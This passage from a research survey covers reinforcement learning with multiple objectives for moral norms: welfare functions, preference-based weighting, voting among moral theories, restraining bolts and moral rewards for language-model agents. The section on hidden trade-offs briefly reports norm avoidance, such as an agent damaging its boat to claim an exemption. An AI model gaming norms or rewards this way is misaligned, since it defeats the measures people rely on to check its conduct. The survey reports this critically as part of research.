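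In arguing against single rewards, Vamplew and colleagues cite the missing equilibria as evidence that vector payoffs create a fundamentally different problem. They also cite work on games in which agents choose their teammates, where having several criteria can rule out a stable grouping even if every agent uses a known weighted sum. For a designer, these results also show a drawback of letting each agent apply its own rule. However, they have limited bearing on Markov games like Harvest and Cleanup. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) points out that earlier work on equilibria with vector payoffs covers one-shot games and does not extend to Markov games.

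### A public good with two rewards

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities*, studied how non-linear rules affect cooperation. In a public goods game, each player has some coins and either invests them all or keeps them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and divides the result equally among all players, including those who kept their coins. With n players, each player earns more by keeping their coins whenever f is below n, but whenever f is above 1, the group earns more if everyone invests.

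Each agent receives its share of the public good and the coins it kept as separate rewards. It combines its expected returns from the two, $g_C$ and $g_I$, with the rule

$$u = (g_C)^{\beta} + g_I$$

At β = 1 this is the ordinary game. Orzan and colleagues call agents with β below 1 risk-averse and agents with β above 1 risk-seeking, because the public good is the uncertain part. With two players, 4 coins each and f = 1.5, an agent's choices are worth:

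| β | Partner invests: invest / keep | Partner keeps: invest / keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 / 5.7 | 1.7 / 4 |
| 1 | 6 / 7 | 3 / 4 |
| 2 | 36 / 13 | 9 / 4 |

At β = 2 the dilemma disappears because investing is better whatever the partner does. Risk cannot explain this, since the partner's choice is certain in every cell. The exponent also makes the public good count for more, much as a heavier weight on the group's gain would.

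When f = 0.5, investing destroys half the coins. A high enough β can still make an agent invest if its partner is likely enough to invest too. The partner's probability of investing must be above about 0.6 at β = 3, 0.4 at β = 4 and 0.2 at β = 6. The supplement to *Learning in Multi-Objective Public Goods Games with Non-Linear Utilities* shows mutual investment appearing as an additional equilibrium at β = 2.5. Agents that care strongly about the public good can therefore cooperate even when doing so leaves both with fewer coins.

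In the learning experiments, the researchers repeatedly drew four agents from a pool of 20 to play ten rounds, with f chosen at random between 0.5 and 6.5. The agents used a deep Q-network with a separate estimate for each reward, and chose actions using the rule above. Training lasted 20,000 episodes, with 20 runs per condition. In some conditions the agents saw only a noisy value of f, where the random noise had a standard deviation of 2.

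- At β = 1 without noise, agents learned to invest when f was above 4 and to keep their coins when it was below 1. In between, some invested.
- At β = 0.5, they moved strongly towards keeping their coins in every game, even at f = 6.5, where investing is best for everyone in the ordinary game.
- At β = 2 and above, they invested far more in every game.
- Noise increased investment where f was low. An agent that cannot tell a bad project from a good one tends to treat them alike.

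At β = 2 and f = 0.5, the agents settled on neither action. Orzan and colleagues attribute this to there being two equilibria, although in a single round keeping is always better at these values. The length of the game probably explains the difference. If the other three players invest, an agent scores 2² = 4 in one round by investing and 1.5² + 4 = 6.25 by keeping. Over ten discounted rounds, the returns are nearly ten times as large, and investing scores about 366 while keeping scores about 244, because the rule squares the return from the public good but not the coins an agent keeps. With a non-linear rule like this one, a longer episode or a smaller unit of currency can reverse the agent's choice.

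Orzan and colleagues also gave each agent its own β, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, cooperation broke down even at f = 6.5. Wider spreads increased cooperation, but those results are harder to interpret because an agent with a negative β prefers a smaller public good. At a standard deviation of 3, more than a third of draws are negative.

The researchers measured the group's loss by comparing the best possible total utility with the total at the worst equilibrium. For β below 0.5 they found no loss, because mutual defection also gave the highest total utility under the agents' own rules. Counting coins instead of utility does show a loss: at f = 1.5, two defectors have 4 each, while two investors would have 6 each.

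### Four ways to score a distribution

If the vector has one entry per agent, a welfare function turns it into a single score. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) observes that with a single agent, the usual welfare functions all reduce to maximising that agent's return. With several agents, a designer has to choose one. Asking only for an equilibrium is also a choice, and in one of the paper's examples it means accepting a total welfare of 2 when 6 was possible.

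If $G_{(1)}$ is the lowest return in the group, $G_{(2)}$ the next lowest and so on, four common choices are

$$\text{sum: } \sum_i G_i \qquad \text{maximin: } \min_i G_i \qquad \text{generalised Gini: } \sum_i w_i\, G_{(i)} \qquad \text{Nash product: } \prod_i G_i$$

The generalised Gini function gives the most weight to the worst-off agent, whoever that is, and progressively less to better-off agents. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the last three to expected returns, which is the scalarised expected returns (SER) criterion.

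Suppose two fishers share a lake, one with an old boat and one with a new boat. Giving the new boat more of the season increases the total harvest. The Gini column uses weights of 2 and 1.

| Plan | Old boat (tons) | New boat (tons) | Sum | Minimum | Generalised Gini | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 31 | 35 | 4 | 39 | 124 |
| 2 | 7 | 27 | 34 | 7 | 41 | 189 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 200 |
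| 4 | 12 | 13 | 25 | 12 | 37 | 156 |

Each function selects a different plan. The sum selects plan 1, the generalised Gini selects plan 2, the Nash product selects plan 3 and maximin selects plan 4.

A fixed weighted sum can reproduce any of these choices. If the old boat's catch has a weight of w and the new boat's a weight of 1, the sum selects plan 1 when w is below 1.33, plan 2 up to 2.33, plan 3 up to 3.5 and plan 4 above that. But each weight is attached to a particular fisher. When w is 2, the sum selects plan 2, but if the fishers swap boats and keep their weights, it selects plan 1, which gives the fisher with the higher weight 31 tons and the other 4. The generalised Gini still selects plan 2 after the swap. Of the four functions, only the sum is itself a fixed weighted sum.

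Some fair policies cannot be selected with any fixed weights. If the entries in the earlier lake policies A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10) are two fishers' catches, the Nash product and the generalised Gini both select B, as maximin does.

The Nash product is a compromise between the sum and maximin. *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) recommends it partly because it penalises inequality more gently than maximin does. The paper also mentions that multiplying everyone's payoff by the same constant leaves the best choice unchanged, which is true of all four functions. The product's advantage is that the designer can also rescale one agent's payoff alone without changing the ranking, which helps when agents have no common unit. However, the product needs positive returns. In a version of Harvest with heavy fines, two agents at −50 would have a product of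 2,500, the same as two agents at 50.

One system can use the vector in both ways. In *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026), each agent takes a weighted sum of the entries in its own reward vector, and the system then looks for the choice with the highest Nash product across agents.

### Learning fair policies

Inequity aversion and the RAWL·E bonus build fairness into each agent's reward, whereas fair MORL trains a policy to maximise a welfare function over a vector of returns. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer used the generalised Gini as the welfare function in 2020. Later work extended their approach to cooperating agents without a central controller, and other researchers developed versions for the Nash product and maximin. *FairDICE* (2025) extends fair MORL to learning from recorded data, and *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) offers portfolios of policies for different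 welfare functions. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) applies α-fairness, a family of welfare functions that includes a logarithmic form of the Nash product, to groups of learners.

Most of this work produces a single policy. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) instead trains one network that takes the Gini weights as an input, so a user can choose them at deployment. The rewards remain a vector during training, and the Gini function combines them whenever the agent selects an action. The user can choose how much inequality to accept but, because the function is impartial, cannot favour a particular recipient.

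The comparison covers three versions. The simplest applies the Gini function to expected future rewards. The second adds the reward totals accumulated so far, which non-linear rules require. The third also lets the agent choose actions at random.

In their resource-gathering test, one agent moves around a grid of 25 cells that holds one gold piece, one gem and two stones. Gold and gems are worth 1 each and stones 0.4, and each item reappears at random after the agent collects it. The reward has one entry for each type of resource. These entries represent three users, so a fair agent collects the three types evenly. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds and compared the new versions with three existing MORL algorithms. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set of policies covers, relative to a worst-case point.

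| Method | Hypervolume (× 10⁵) | Undominated policies |
|---|---|---|
| PCN | 11.7 | 6 |
| GPI | 7.3 | 43 |
| Envelope | 17.5 | 20 |
| Gini | 16.9 | 31 |
| Gini with running totals | 20.4 | 34 |
| Gini with running totals and random actions | 24.4 | 36 |

PCN and GPI both collected resources fairly evenly but did poorly overall, with PCN collecting the fewest. Envelope collected more but had the most uneven mix. All three new versions scored higher on Gini welfare, as expected, since only they were trained to maximise it. Hypervolume is better evidence, because it rose with each addition even though no version was trained on it. The version with random actions collected the most resources, though less evenly than the other two new versions. The experiment has only one agent, so it tests whether a single decision-maker allocates fairly, not whether several agents would cooperate.

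Siddique and colleagues also prove that the convex coverage set, which a weight sweep approximates, contains a policy that maximises the Gini function, but only if the set includes random mixtures. At the lake, the Gini function would then select an even mixture of A and C, while a weight sweep does not determine the proportions.

That mixture leaves one fisher with nothing every season, and neither a welfare function applied to averages nor an equality measure based on total returns reflects this. *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) studies groups of two to ten Q-learners that compete repeatedly for a prize only one of them can win outright. In groups of three or more, returns looked fair, with the average over 92 per cent of the highest agent's. But the learners scored 7 to 35 per cent worse than agents acting at random on one measure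 of turn-taking, so some of them faced long and unpredictable waits.

An agent that remembered who had received what could correct such gaps, but this kind of memory usually requires many more states. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) addresses this problem by giving older allocations less weight, much as Hughes and colleagues smoothed rewards for their inequity-averse agents.

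### Giving the social objective to an allocator

In the experiments described so far, the agents who act have the social objective. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) instead give that objective to a planner that divides the common resource, while the individuals pursue their own interests.

The simulation has 50 individuals in a network, with four neighbours each on average. Every individual is the centre of a pool that it shares with its neighbours. Cooperators contribute to all the pools they belong to, and defectors contribute nothing. Each pool grows by 50 per cent, up to a cap that rises with the number and share of cooperators, and its contents go back to its members. Individuals also use up resources at every step, and those with too little left can no longer contribute. Each individual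 compares itself with a random neighbour and tends to copy the neighbour's strategy if it yields more, rather than learning by reinforcement.

Two simple sharing rules fail in different ways. When every member gets an equal share, defectors receive as much as contributors but give nothing, so others copy them and both cooperation and resources fall almost to zero. Inequality is also close to zero in three of the four network types, because everyone is equally poor. When shares are proportional to contributions, about half the individuals keep cooperating, but the Gini coefficient rises to about 0.65. Defectors receive nothing, run out of resources and cannot contribute again, even if contributing would now benefit them.

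The planner is a neural network that takes as input everyone's resources, contributions and position in the social network, and outputs how to split each pool. Its only reward is the population's average resources at the next step. In 200-step tests on networks with a few highly connected hubs, it raised cooperation to nearly 1, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Because hubs belong to more pools, about as much inequality would remain if everyone cooperated and shared equally.

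The reward contains no term for fairness. Inequality probably stayed low because an impoverished person cannot contribute, so the planner had to keep people above the minimum to maximise the average. Where the poor contribute little to output anyway, the same reward would give a planner no reason to protect them.

The planner also relied on imitating existing rules. Trained alone, it reached an average cooperation level of 0.05, and none of its eight runs exceeded the 0.9 needed to count as a success. Imitating the equal and proportional rules early in training raised the average to 0.61, but still no run succeeded. Seven of eight runs succeeded when the planner also imitated a third rule, which shifts between equal and proportional sharing according to the state of the pool.

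Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner's behaviour with a simpler rule that divides each pool partly equally, partly in proportion to contributions, and partly by leaving resources with the individual at its centre. The mix depends on that individual's number of neighbours and the wealth of the neighbourhood. Poorly connected individuals keep more of their own pool in some conditions, those with a moderate number of neighbours share mostly by contribution, and rich hubs share more equally. In tests of 20,000 steps on new networks, the planner's results deteriorated in two of the four network types, while the simpler rule sustained high cooperation and low inequality in all four.

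This approach doesn't require building a norm into the individuals, but the allocator must control the resource and see who contributed. A public fund or an online platform could meet those conditions. On an open lake, each fisher keeps what they catch, so the allocator has nothing to divide until someone has the power to collect the fish.

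## Choosing and revising the trade-off

Someone has to decide how much a norm matters relative to the task and to other norms. In most experiments so far, the researchers decided this themselves by setting a weight, a threshold or a welfare function. Others have tried to derive the trade-off from people's choices between behaviours, votes among moral theories, or a ranking of norms. These methods differ in how much work it takes to change the trade-off later.

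### Weights from comparisons

Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, use people's choices between pairs of behaviours to combine rewards that an algorithm has learned from demonstrations.

The algorithm first learns a separate reward function from each expert's demonstrations. One neural network imitates the expert while a second learns to tell the imitation from the original, and the second network's judgements provide the reward. The designer can add a hand-written task reward to the resulting vector. The algorithm then searches for the weights:

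1. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, with all of them equally likely.
2. It trains the agent on a weighted sum of the rewards, using the average weights.
3. From the agent's recent behaviour, it selects the pair of episodes whose comparison should rule out the most weights, and a person chooses the better one.
4. It updates the distribution and returns to step 2.

The update assumes that a person with weights **w** prefers episode A to episode B with probability

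$$P(A \succ B \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(A)}}{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(A)} + e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}(B)}}$$

where **r**(A) is the vector of total rewards in episode A. Suppose the task weight at the lake is 1 and the moral weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. Measured in units of 10 tons, the large catch earns (2, −1) and the small catch (1, 0). A person would choose the small catch with probability 0.38 at the lower weight and 0.73 at the higher one. If they do choose it, the probability of the higher weight rises from 50 to 66 per cent. If the rewards were measured in single tons, the same answer would raise it to 99 per cent. To keep one answer from settling so much, Peschl and colleagues rescale each learned reward.

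They tested the method in a simulated emergency, where an agent has 75 steps to rescue six people and operate a fire extinguisher. The task reward covered only the extinguisher, so the algorithm used 50 demonstrations to learn the value of rescuing people. Each comparison favoured the episode that saved more people, with time at the extinguisher breaking ties. After 25 comparisons, the agent saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 steps at the extinguisher. An agent that learned a single reward from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.6 people and spent 12 steps there. The gap between the two agents overstates the benefit of separate rewards, because the second agent had neither the demonstrations nor the task reward.

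In a delivery task, one set of demonstrations showed an agent helping people and the other showed it cleaning, and in both the agent avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then supplied comparisons that favoured breaking vases, but the agent still learned to break fewer. They regard this as protection against malicious answers, as long as every demonstrator behaves well. It would also block a well-meant correction, because if both demonstrators had broken vases, no weighting of their rewards could have taught the agent to avoid breaking them.

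Several experts can provide demonstrations, but one person's comparisons determine the final weights. In these tests, a program made the comparisons in place of a person. When 10 per cent of its answers were random, the agent's behaviour matched the requested priorities much less closely. Real people are also unlikely to be perfectly consistent.

### Votes among moral theories

A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) give each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct. The simplest approach would be to weight each theory's reward by its credence and add the results, but this requires a common scale. If one theory's scores were a million times larger only because of the units, they would dominate the total. Ecoffet and Lehman argue that utilitarianism and deontology may have no common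 scale, so they look for rules under which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on its units.

In Nash voting, each theory has its own learner with an equal budget of votes for the episode. The learners spend votes for or against the available actions, and the agent takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Variance voting removes the strategy. Each theory has a Q-function, and the agent adds up the standardised values:

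$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_i C_i \, \frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence of theory i, $\mu_i$ is the average of its values over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ is their typical spread. Doubling a theory's values also doubles their spread, so the units cancel.

One test case is a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people. The agent can do nothing, switch the trolley to a track with two people on it, or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. The utilitarian score counts everyone harmed, while the deontological score counts only harm that the agent causes and treats pushing as worse than switching.

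| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Deontological score | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Variance voting, equal credences | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 |

The last row assumes that the agent faces only this decision, which gives both theories a spread of 1.7. Switching is neither theory's first choice, but it wins whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25 and 75 per cent. Nash voting almost never selected switching in the experiments, because the learner with the higher credence could put its whole budget on its favourite action. Training with Nash voting was also often unstable.

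The weakness of variance voting is that options nobody wants can affect the result. Suppose an agent must choose between letting a trolley hit five people and switching it towards one. These options score −5 and −1 under utilitarianism and 0 and −1 under deontology, so equal credences in the two theories produce a tie. Adding a doomsday button, which is the worst option under both theories with scores of −300 and −10, raises the utilitarian spread from 2 to 140 and the deontological spread from 0.5 to 4.5. Switching then wins only if the credence in utilitarianism is above 89 per cent.

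Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in trained agents. Giving an agent a new ability can therefore change its moral trade-off even if nobody's views have changed. A better voting rule could help only to a limited extent. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, any deterministic rule that never picks an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative must either be open to such effects or let one theory determine the outcome.

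Both schemes keep the theories separate during training and combine them each time the agent acts. If the learners take the credences as an input and are trained on many different values, the designer can later change the credences without retraining. Once the spreads stop changing, variance voting is equivalent to a weighted sum with weights of $C_i/\sigma_i$, so a single merged reward could produce the same behaviour for one fixed set of credences. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest basing the credences on the designer's beliefs or on a survey of the people affected.

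### Ranked norms and restraining bolts

A community may find it easier to rank its norms than to assign them probabilities or weights. The best-developed method for this grew out of the restraining bolt, named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), an authority writes rules in temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "reach the market before sunset". The agent earns an extra reward when its behaviour satisfies a rule. A small automaton tracks progress on each rule and becomes part of the state, giving the agent the memory these rules require.

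Rewarding compliance can backfire when a norm is conditional. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), written by two of the researchers who later revised the method, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. Logically, a car also complies with this rule when there are no pedestrians, so it could keep earning the reward by driving around without ever reaching its destination.

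*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore penalises violations instead. But designers had to find the size of each penalty by trial and error, which was especially awkward when norms conflicted, and they had to retrain the agent after every change to the norms. In the earlier *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022), a theorem prover decides during training which actions to penalise, and this method worked with several MORL algorithms whatever the size of the penalty.

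Ordered normative restraining bolts, which Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan introduced in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, calculate the penalties from a ranking. The method extends ethical embedding:

1. The designer describes what violates each norm and ranks the norms. Each norm becomes an objective that scores −1 per violation.
2. An algorithm computes the convex hull of policies for the task and all the norms.
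3. From the hull, it selects the policy with the fewest expected violations of the top norm, then of the second, and so on, with earlier violations counting for more.
4. A linear program, a standard optimisation method, finds the smallest penalties at which this policy scores higher than every other policy on the hull.
5. The agent learns from the weighted sum but keeps a separate Q-function for each norm.

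In their experiment, a merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. The top norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market leads through one such area. With the second norm alone, the merchant circled near home until time ran out. With both norms, it crossed the unavoidable dangerous area but stayed out of another, even though the route through it offered more resources.

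The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though the deadline norm ranks higher. This is probably because the task already rewards the merchant for going to the market, whereas the danger penalty has to outweigh the reward from extra resources along the dangerous route. A designer setting penalties by hand would probably have given the deadline norm the larger one.

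To test a change of norms, the researchers banned cutting wood but made an exception after 15 steps for a merchant who had no wood. The merchant passed the first tree, cut wood at the second and then obeyed the ban. The agent can suspend or restore a learned norm by changing that norm's weight when it chooses actions. The designer may need to rerun the linear program, but not the much slower convex hull calculation.

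The stored Q-values assume that the agent will keep following its old policy, so this shortcut of choosing actions by the new weights gives a policy at least as good as the old one under the revised norms, but not necessarily the best one. The merchant test also covers only one planned change in one small world.

Calculating the penalties for just two norms took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) also point out that under a strict ranking, a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions would never leave the garage, since every trip carries some risk. They therefore use a softer ranking, in which a large improvement on a lower norm can justify a slight loss on a higher one. To find suitable penalties, they train agents with many combinations of them.

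They tested this in Pac-Man with two conflicting norms. The higher-ranked norm was to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, and the lower-ranked norm was never to eat ghosts. Without norms, an agent failed to eat a ghost in time in 73 per cent of games and ate 3.6 ghosts per game. With them, it failed in 4 per cent and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, barely more than the one that the higher-ranked norm requires. Its average score fell from 1,498 to 909. The search needed five agents for each of 100 combinations. Each agent took about five hours, so the search would take roughly 2,500 hours on a single processor core.

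### When a community tightens its limit

Suppose the community at the 100-ton lake lowers its monthly limit from 10 tons per fisher to 8. The moral reward is still −1 for every ton above the limit.

| Catch | (Task, moral) with limit of 10 | (Task, moral) with limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 tons | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |
| 10 tons | (10, 0) | (10, −2) |
| 20 tons | (20, −10) | (20, −12) |

Under reward embedding with a weight of 2, the best catch falls from 10 tons to 8. A catch of 10 tons used to score 10 and now scores 6, while a catch of 8 tons still scores 8. The designer has to change the moral reward and retrain the policy but can keep the weight, because each excess ton still earns 1 point and incurs a 2-point penalty.

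This depends on how the designer wrote the penalty. If it were a flat −1 for any month above the limit, the weight would have to be above 10 under the old limit, where overfishing gains up to 10 tons, and above 12 under the new one, where it gains up to 12. At a weight of 11, an agent that respected the old limit would now catch 20 tons, because that scores 9 and staying within the new limit scores 8. With ethical embedding, the designer would rerun the calculation and find the higher threshold before training.

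A stored set of policies would probably not make the change easy here. Under the old limit, (10, 0) dominates (8, 0), so the algorithm would have discarded the policy the community now wants. If the second objective had been the number of fish left in the lake, neither catch would dominate the other. A method that stores the whole Pareto front would have kept both, and the community could switch. A designer who expects a limit to change should therefore record the underlying quantity separately, not just violations of the current limit.

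The table compares this change with one in which the limit stays the same but the community gives it more or less importance.

| Design | New limit | New importance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward embedding, weight set by hand | Moral reward, policy and possibly the weight | Weight and policy |
| Ethical embedding | Moral reward, weight and policy | Weight and policy, if the ranking changes |
| Weights from comparisons (MORAL) | New demonstrations, comparisons and policy | New comparisons and further training |
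| Votes among theories | Scores and Q-functions of the theories affected | Credences only, if the agent trained with many values |
| Ordered restraining bolts | Violation rule, penalties and policy | Linear program, and retraining for the best policy |
| Stored policy set | Moral reward and the whole set, unless the objectives record the underlying quantity | Choice of policy only |

Planning ahead can reduce the work of revising a trade-off. With ordered restraining bolts, the designer could train the agent on both limits and leave the stricter one switched off. With the Lagrangian method, a designer who constrains the catch directly only has to lower the limit, and further training adjusts both the penalty weight and the policy. In a shared lake, however, one fisher's new policy changes the conditions for the others, so even stored policies need to be tested together.

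Dargasz used the bridge world from the section on ethical embedding to test what has to be retrained when the environment changes but the norm stays the same. After the place where people fall into the water was moved, an agent trained with ethical embedding rescued only 61 of 791 people. Dargasz recalculated the moral weight, which rose from 1.95 to 2.2, and retrained the whole policy. The retrained agent rescued all 817 people who fell in.

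The reason-based agent, which has a separate network for each duty, also failed at first, rescuing 99 of 396, but retraining its rescue network was enough to fix this. Even with separate networks, retraining one can make it necessary to retrain another. When a person blocked a different bridge, Dargasz retrained the network that prevents collisions, and the agent then completed only 586 of 1,000 deliveries until Dargasz retrained the delivery network too. Dargasz acknowledges that more varied training might have avoided some of this retraining.

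### Hidden trade-offs and gamed norms

In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object to reducing moral considerations to a single reward, because this can hide trade-offs and encourage agents to exploit a flawed measure of good conduct. They propose treating virtues as stable dispositions, testing whether an agent stays honest or fair when its incentives or partners change, and reporting each virtue separately. They also suggest penalising agents for departing from a template of virtuous behaviour and letting them learn from imperfect role models.

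Their paper is a research agenda without experiments, but the concern about hidden trade-offs is reasonable. In the Public Civility Game, a weight of 6 would produce an agent that never hits anyone but does not always use the bin, and the agent's single score would not show which duty it was neglecting.

Separate scores would reveal the neglected duty, but they would not stop an agent from exploiting a badly written norm. The compliance reward that encouraged procrastination came from an explicit, separately written rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a related problem called norm avoidance, in which an agent games norms much as other agents game rewards. For example, if a fishing limit exempted boats in need of urgent repair, an agent might learn to damage its boat. Its violation count would stay at zero, so the separate scores would not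 expose the problem.

Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether an agent can use several kinds of ethical guidance without eventually reducing them all to one number. Most of the methods in this section do reduce them, either at each training step or when the agent chooses an action, so their advantage is again that people can inspect and change the parts.

### Who makes the final choice

MORL can leave people to choose among efficient trade-offs, such as policies A and C at the lake. Ecoffet and Lehman's voting schemes choose automatically, but the result still depends on the credences and the voting rule. Similarly, the result depends on who answers the comparisons in MORAL and on who ranks the norms in restraining bolts. Leaving the choice open is useful if the people with the right to make it actually do.

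Vamplew and colleagues suggest consulting the people affected or holding a vote, but warn that this takes time and that voting has known flaws. A single rule fixed in advance might reflect average preferences and overlook minorities. They also describe an agent that chooses among stored policies by watching a user's reactions. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of what the user wants and switches policy. This suits a personal assistant better than a fishery, where one user's displeasure may mean that the limit is working.

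### Rewards and reasons

Dargasz raises a more basic objection. A person who rescues someone can give a reason, such as "she was drowning", and explain why it outweighed the others, but a reward-trained agent only compares totals. A slightly higher chance of drowning may therefore change its choice between conflicting duties, even though nobody chose that threshold for a moral reason. Dargasz also argues that judging acts by numbers attached to their outcomes commits the designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine what is right.

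The last point does not hold for every reward. The deontological reward of Tennant and colleagues penalises defecting against a cooperator, whatever the payoffs, and restraining bolts start from explicit duties and exceptions. But a sum of rewards does not show why one duty took priority over another.

In Dargasz's main test, the reward-trained agent had better outcomes. Over 1,000 episodes, it rescued all 874 people who fell into the water and pushed no one off the bridge. The reason-based agent rescued all 631 who fell in during its own test but pushed someone off in 44 episodes, because its rules put rescue first. The reward-trained agent had learned that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. Dargasz considers this overfitting, since a real rescuer would not know how long someone could stay afloat.

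However, a fixed priority can be just as inappropriate. When Dargasz raised the chance of drowning at each step from 10 to 30 per cent, the reason-based agent's successful rescues fell from 761 to 413 in 1,000 attempts. It still pushed the other person off the bridge about 450 times, because its reasoning didn't include the lower chance of a successful rescue.

The reason-based agent also relies on rewards to learn how to carry out its duties. The program that judged its reasoning required it to stay off an occupied bridge, but the reward penalised it only for pushing someone. The agent therefore learned the right reason but not an adequate way of acting on it, and stepped onto the bridge while people were there.

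### Measured and argued benefits of transparency

Dargasz could identify this mismatch because both the agent's stated duty and its behaviour were visible. In Pac-Man, separate violation counts showed a downside that a total score would have hidden. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler rescored their trained agents under stricter rankings without retraining them, and found that slight improvements on the top norm came with many more violations of the lower one. The experiments also measured some practical benefits of keeping components separate, such as being able to retrain only one network in some cases.

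Separate objectives or explicit reasons may help people understand an agent, trust it appropriately or notice a bad trade-off before deployment, but this is still an untested argument. Programs supplied the comparisons in MORAL and the moral feedback in Dargasz's experiments, and the voting and restraining-bolt experiments did not involve outside participants either. A study could show two groups of fishers the same policies, some of which break the harvest limit, with a single score per policy for one group and a separate score per objective for the other, and compare how many violations each group identifies.

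## Language-model agents

Most of the learners in the previous sections began untrained, but a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, and usually to follow instructions. A moral reward therefore has to change existing dispositions. Because the model can read, a designer can also state a norm in the prompt (the text the model receives before it acts) instead of using a reward.

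Some researchers train a language model on a moral reward and check whether its behavior changes, which tests the reward. Others record how existing models play a game, which tests the models' earlier training and the wording of the prompt. Most of the evidence on shared resources comes from the second kind of study.

### Moral rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, adapted the moral rewards of their earlier table-based agents to Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma, without naming the game, and both players' moves from the previous round. The model then chose "action1" (cooperate) or "action2" (defect). Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the cooperator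 0.

The researchers trained the model for 1,000 episodes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the model in small steps to make well-rewarded answers more likely. PPO for language models usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so that it can still write coherently. Even when the reward is purely moral, training with this penalty balances the reward against staying close to the model's earlier behaviour.

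Three of the rewards were familiar: the model's own payoff (the game reward), the utilitarian sum, and the deontological penalty, which was reduced from 5 points to 3. A fourth, game + deontological, was the model's own payoff minus that penalty. The model received −6 for any answer other than the two labels.

The last reward, which Tennant and colleagues call multi-objective, is a form of reward embedding because they add the payoff and penalty before the model learns from them. Defecting raises the payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, but it brings a penalty of 3 if the opponent has just cooperated. Judged one round at a time, the combined reward therefore favours tit for tat, which respects the norm and resists exploitation, a combination the mixed agent of 2023 never achieved. When trained against a tit-for-tat program, the model cooperated and defected about equally often but learned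 to avoid defecting against a cooperator.

The deontological model followed the norm almost 100 per cent of the time, and the utilitarian model learned mutual cooperation. The game-reward model learned to defect, although steady cooperation against tit for tat yields a payoff of 3 per round and steady defection only 1. Apparently it learned from each round's immediate payoff and did not account for the lower payoffs that follow defection.

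The prompt also included the question of which action would achieve the highest score in points, so the moral rewards trained the model to act against its instructions. This makes the test of the norm demanding, but a model could pass it by learning to ignore that question.

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for 500 more, without ever adding the two objectives together. The models partly unlearned their selfish strategy. They cooperated less during training than models that had received only moral rewards, but played much like those models in later tests.

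### How far the training carries over

Tennant and colleagues then had the trained models play the Prisoner's Dilemma and four other two-player games against a random opponent, with the actions relabelled "action3" and "action4". The deontological models almost never defected against a cooperator in any of the five games. The utilitarian models cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where the highest total payoff requires defecting. They had learned to cooperate, which maximises the total payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

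Some of this transfer may be even shallower. Cooperation was the lower-numbered action in both the old and new labels, so a model that had learned to favour the first option would appear to have kept its values. The models' behaviour changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of the training labels. The models also tended to repeat their Prisoner's Dilemma pattern in unrelated prompts that used those labels but had no payoff table.

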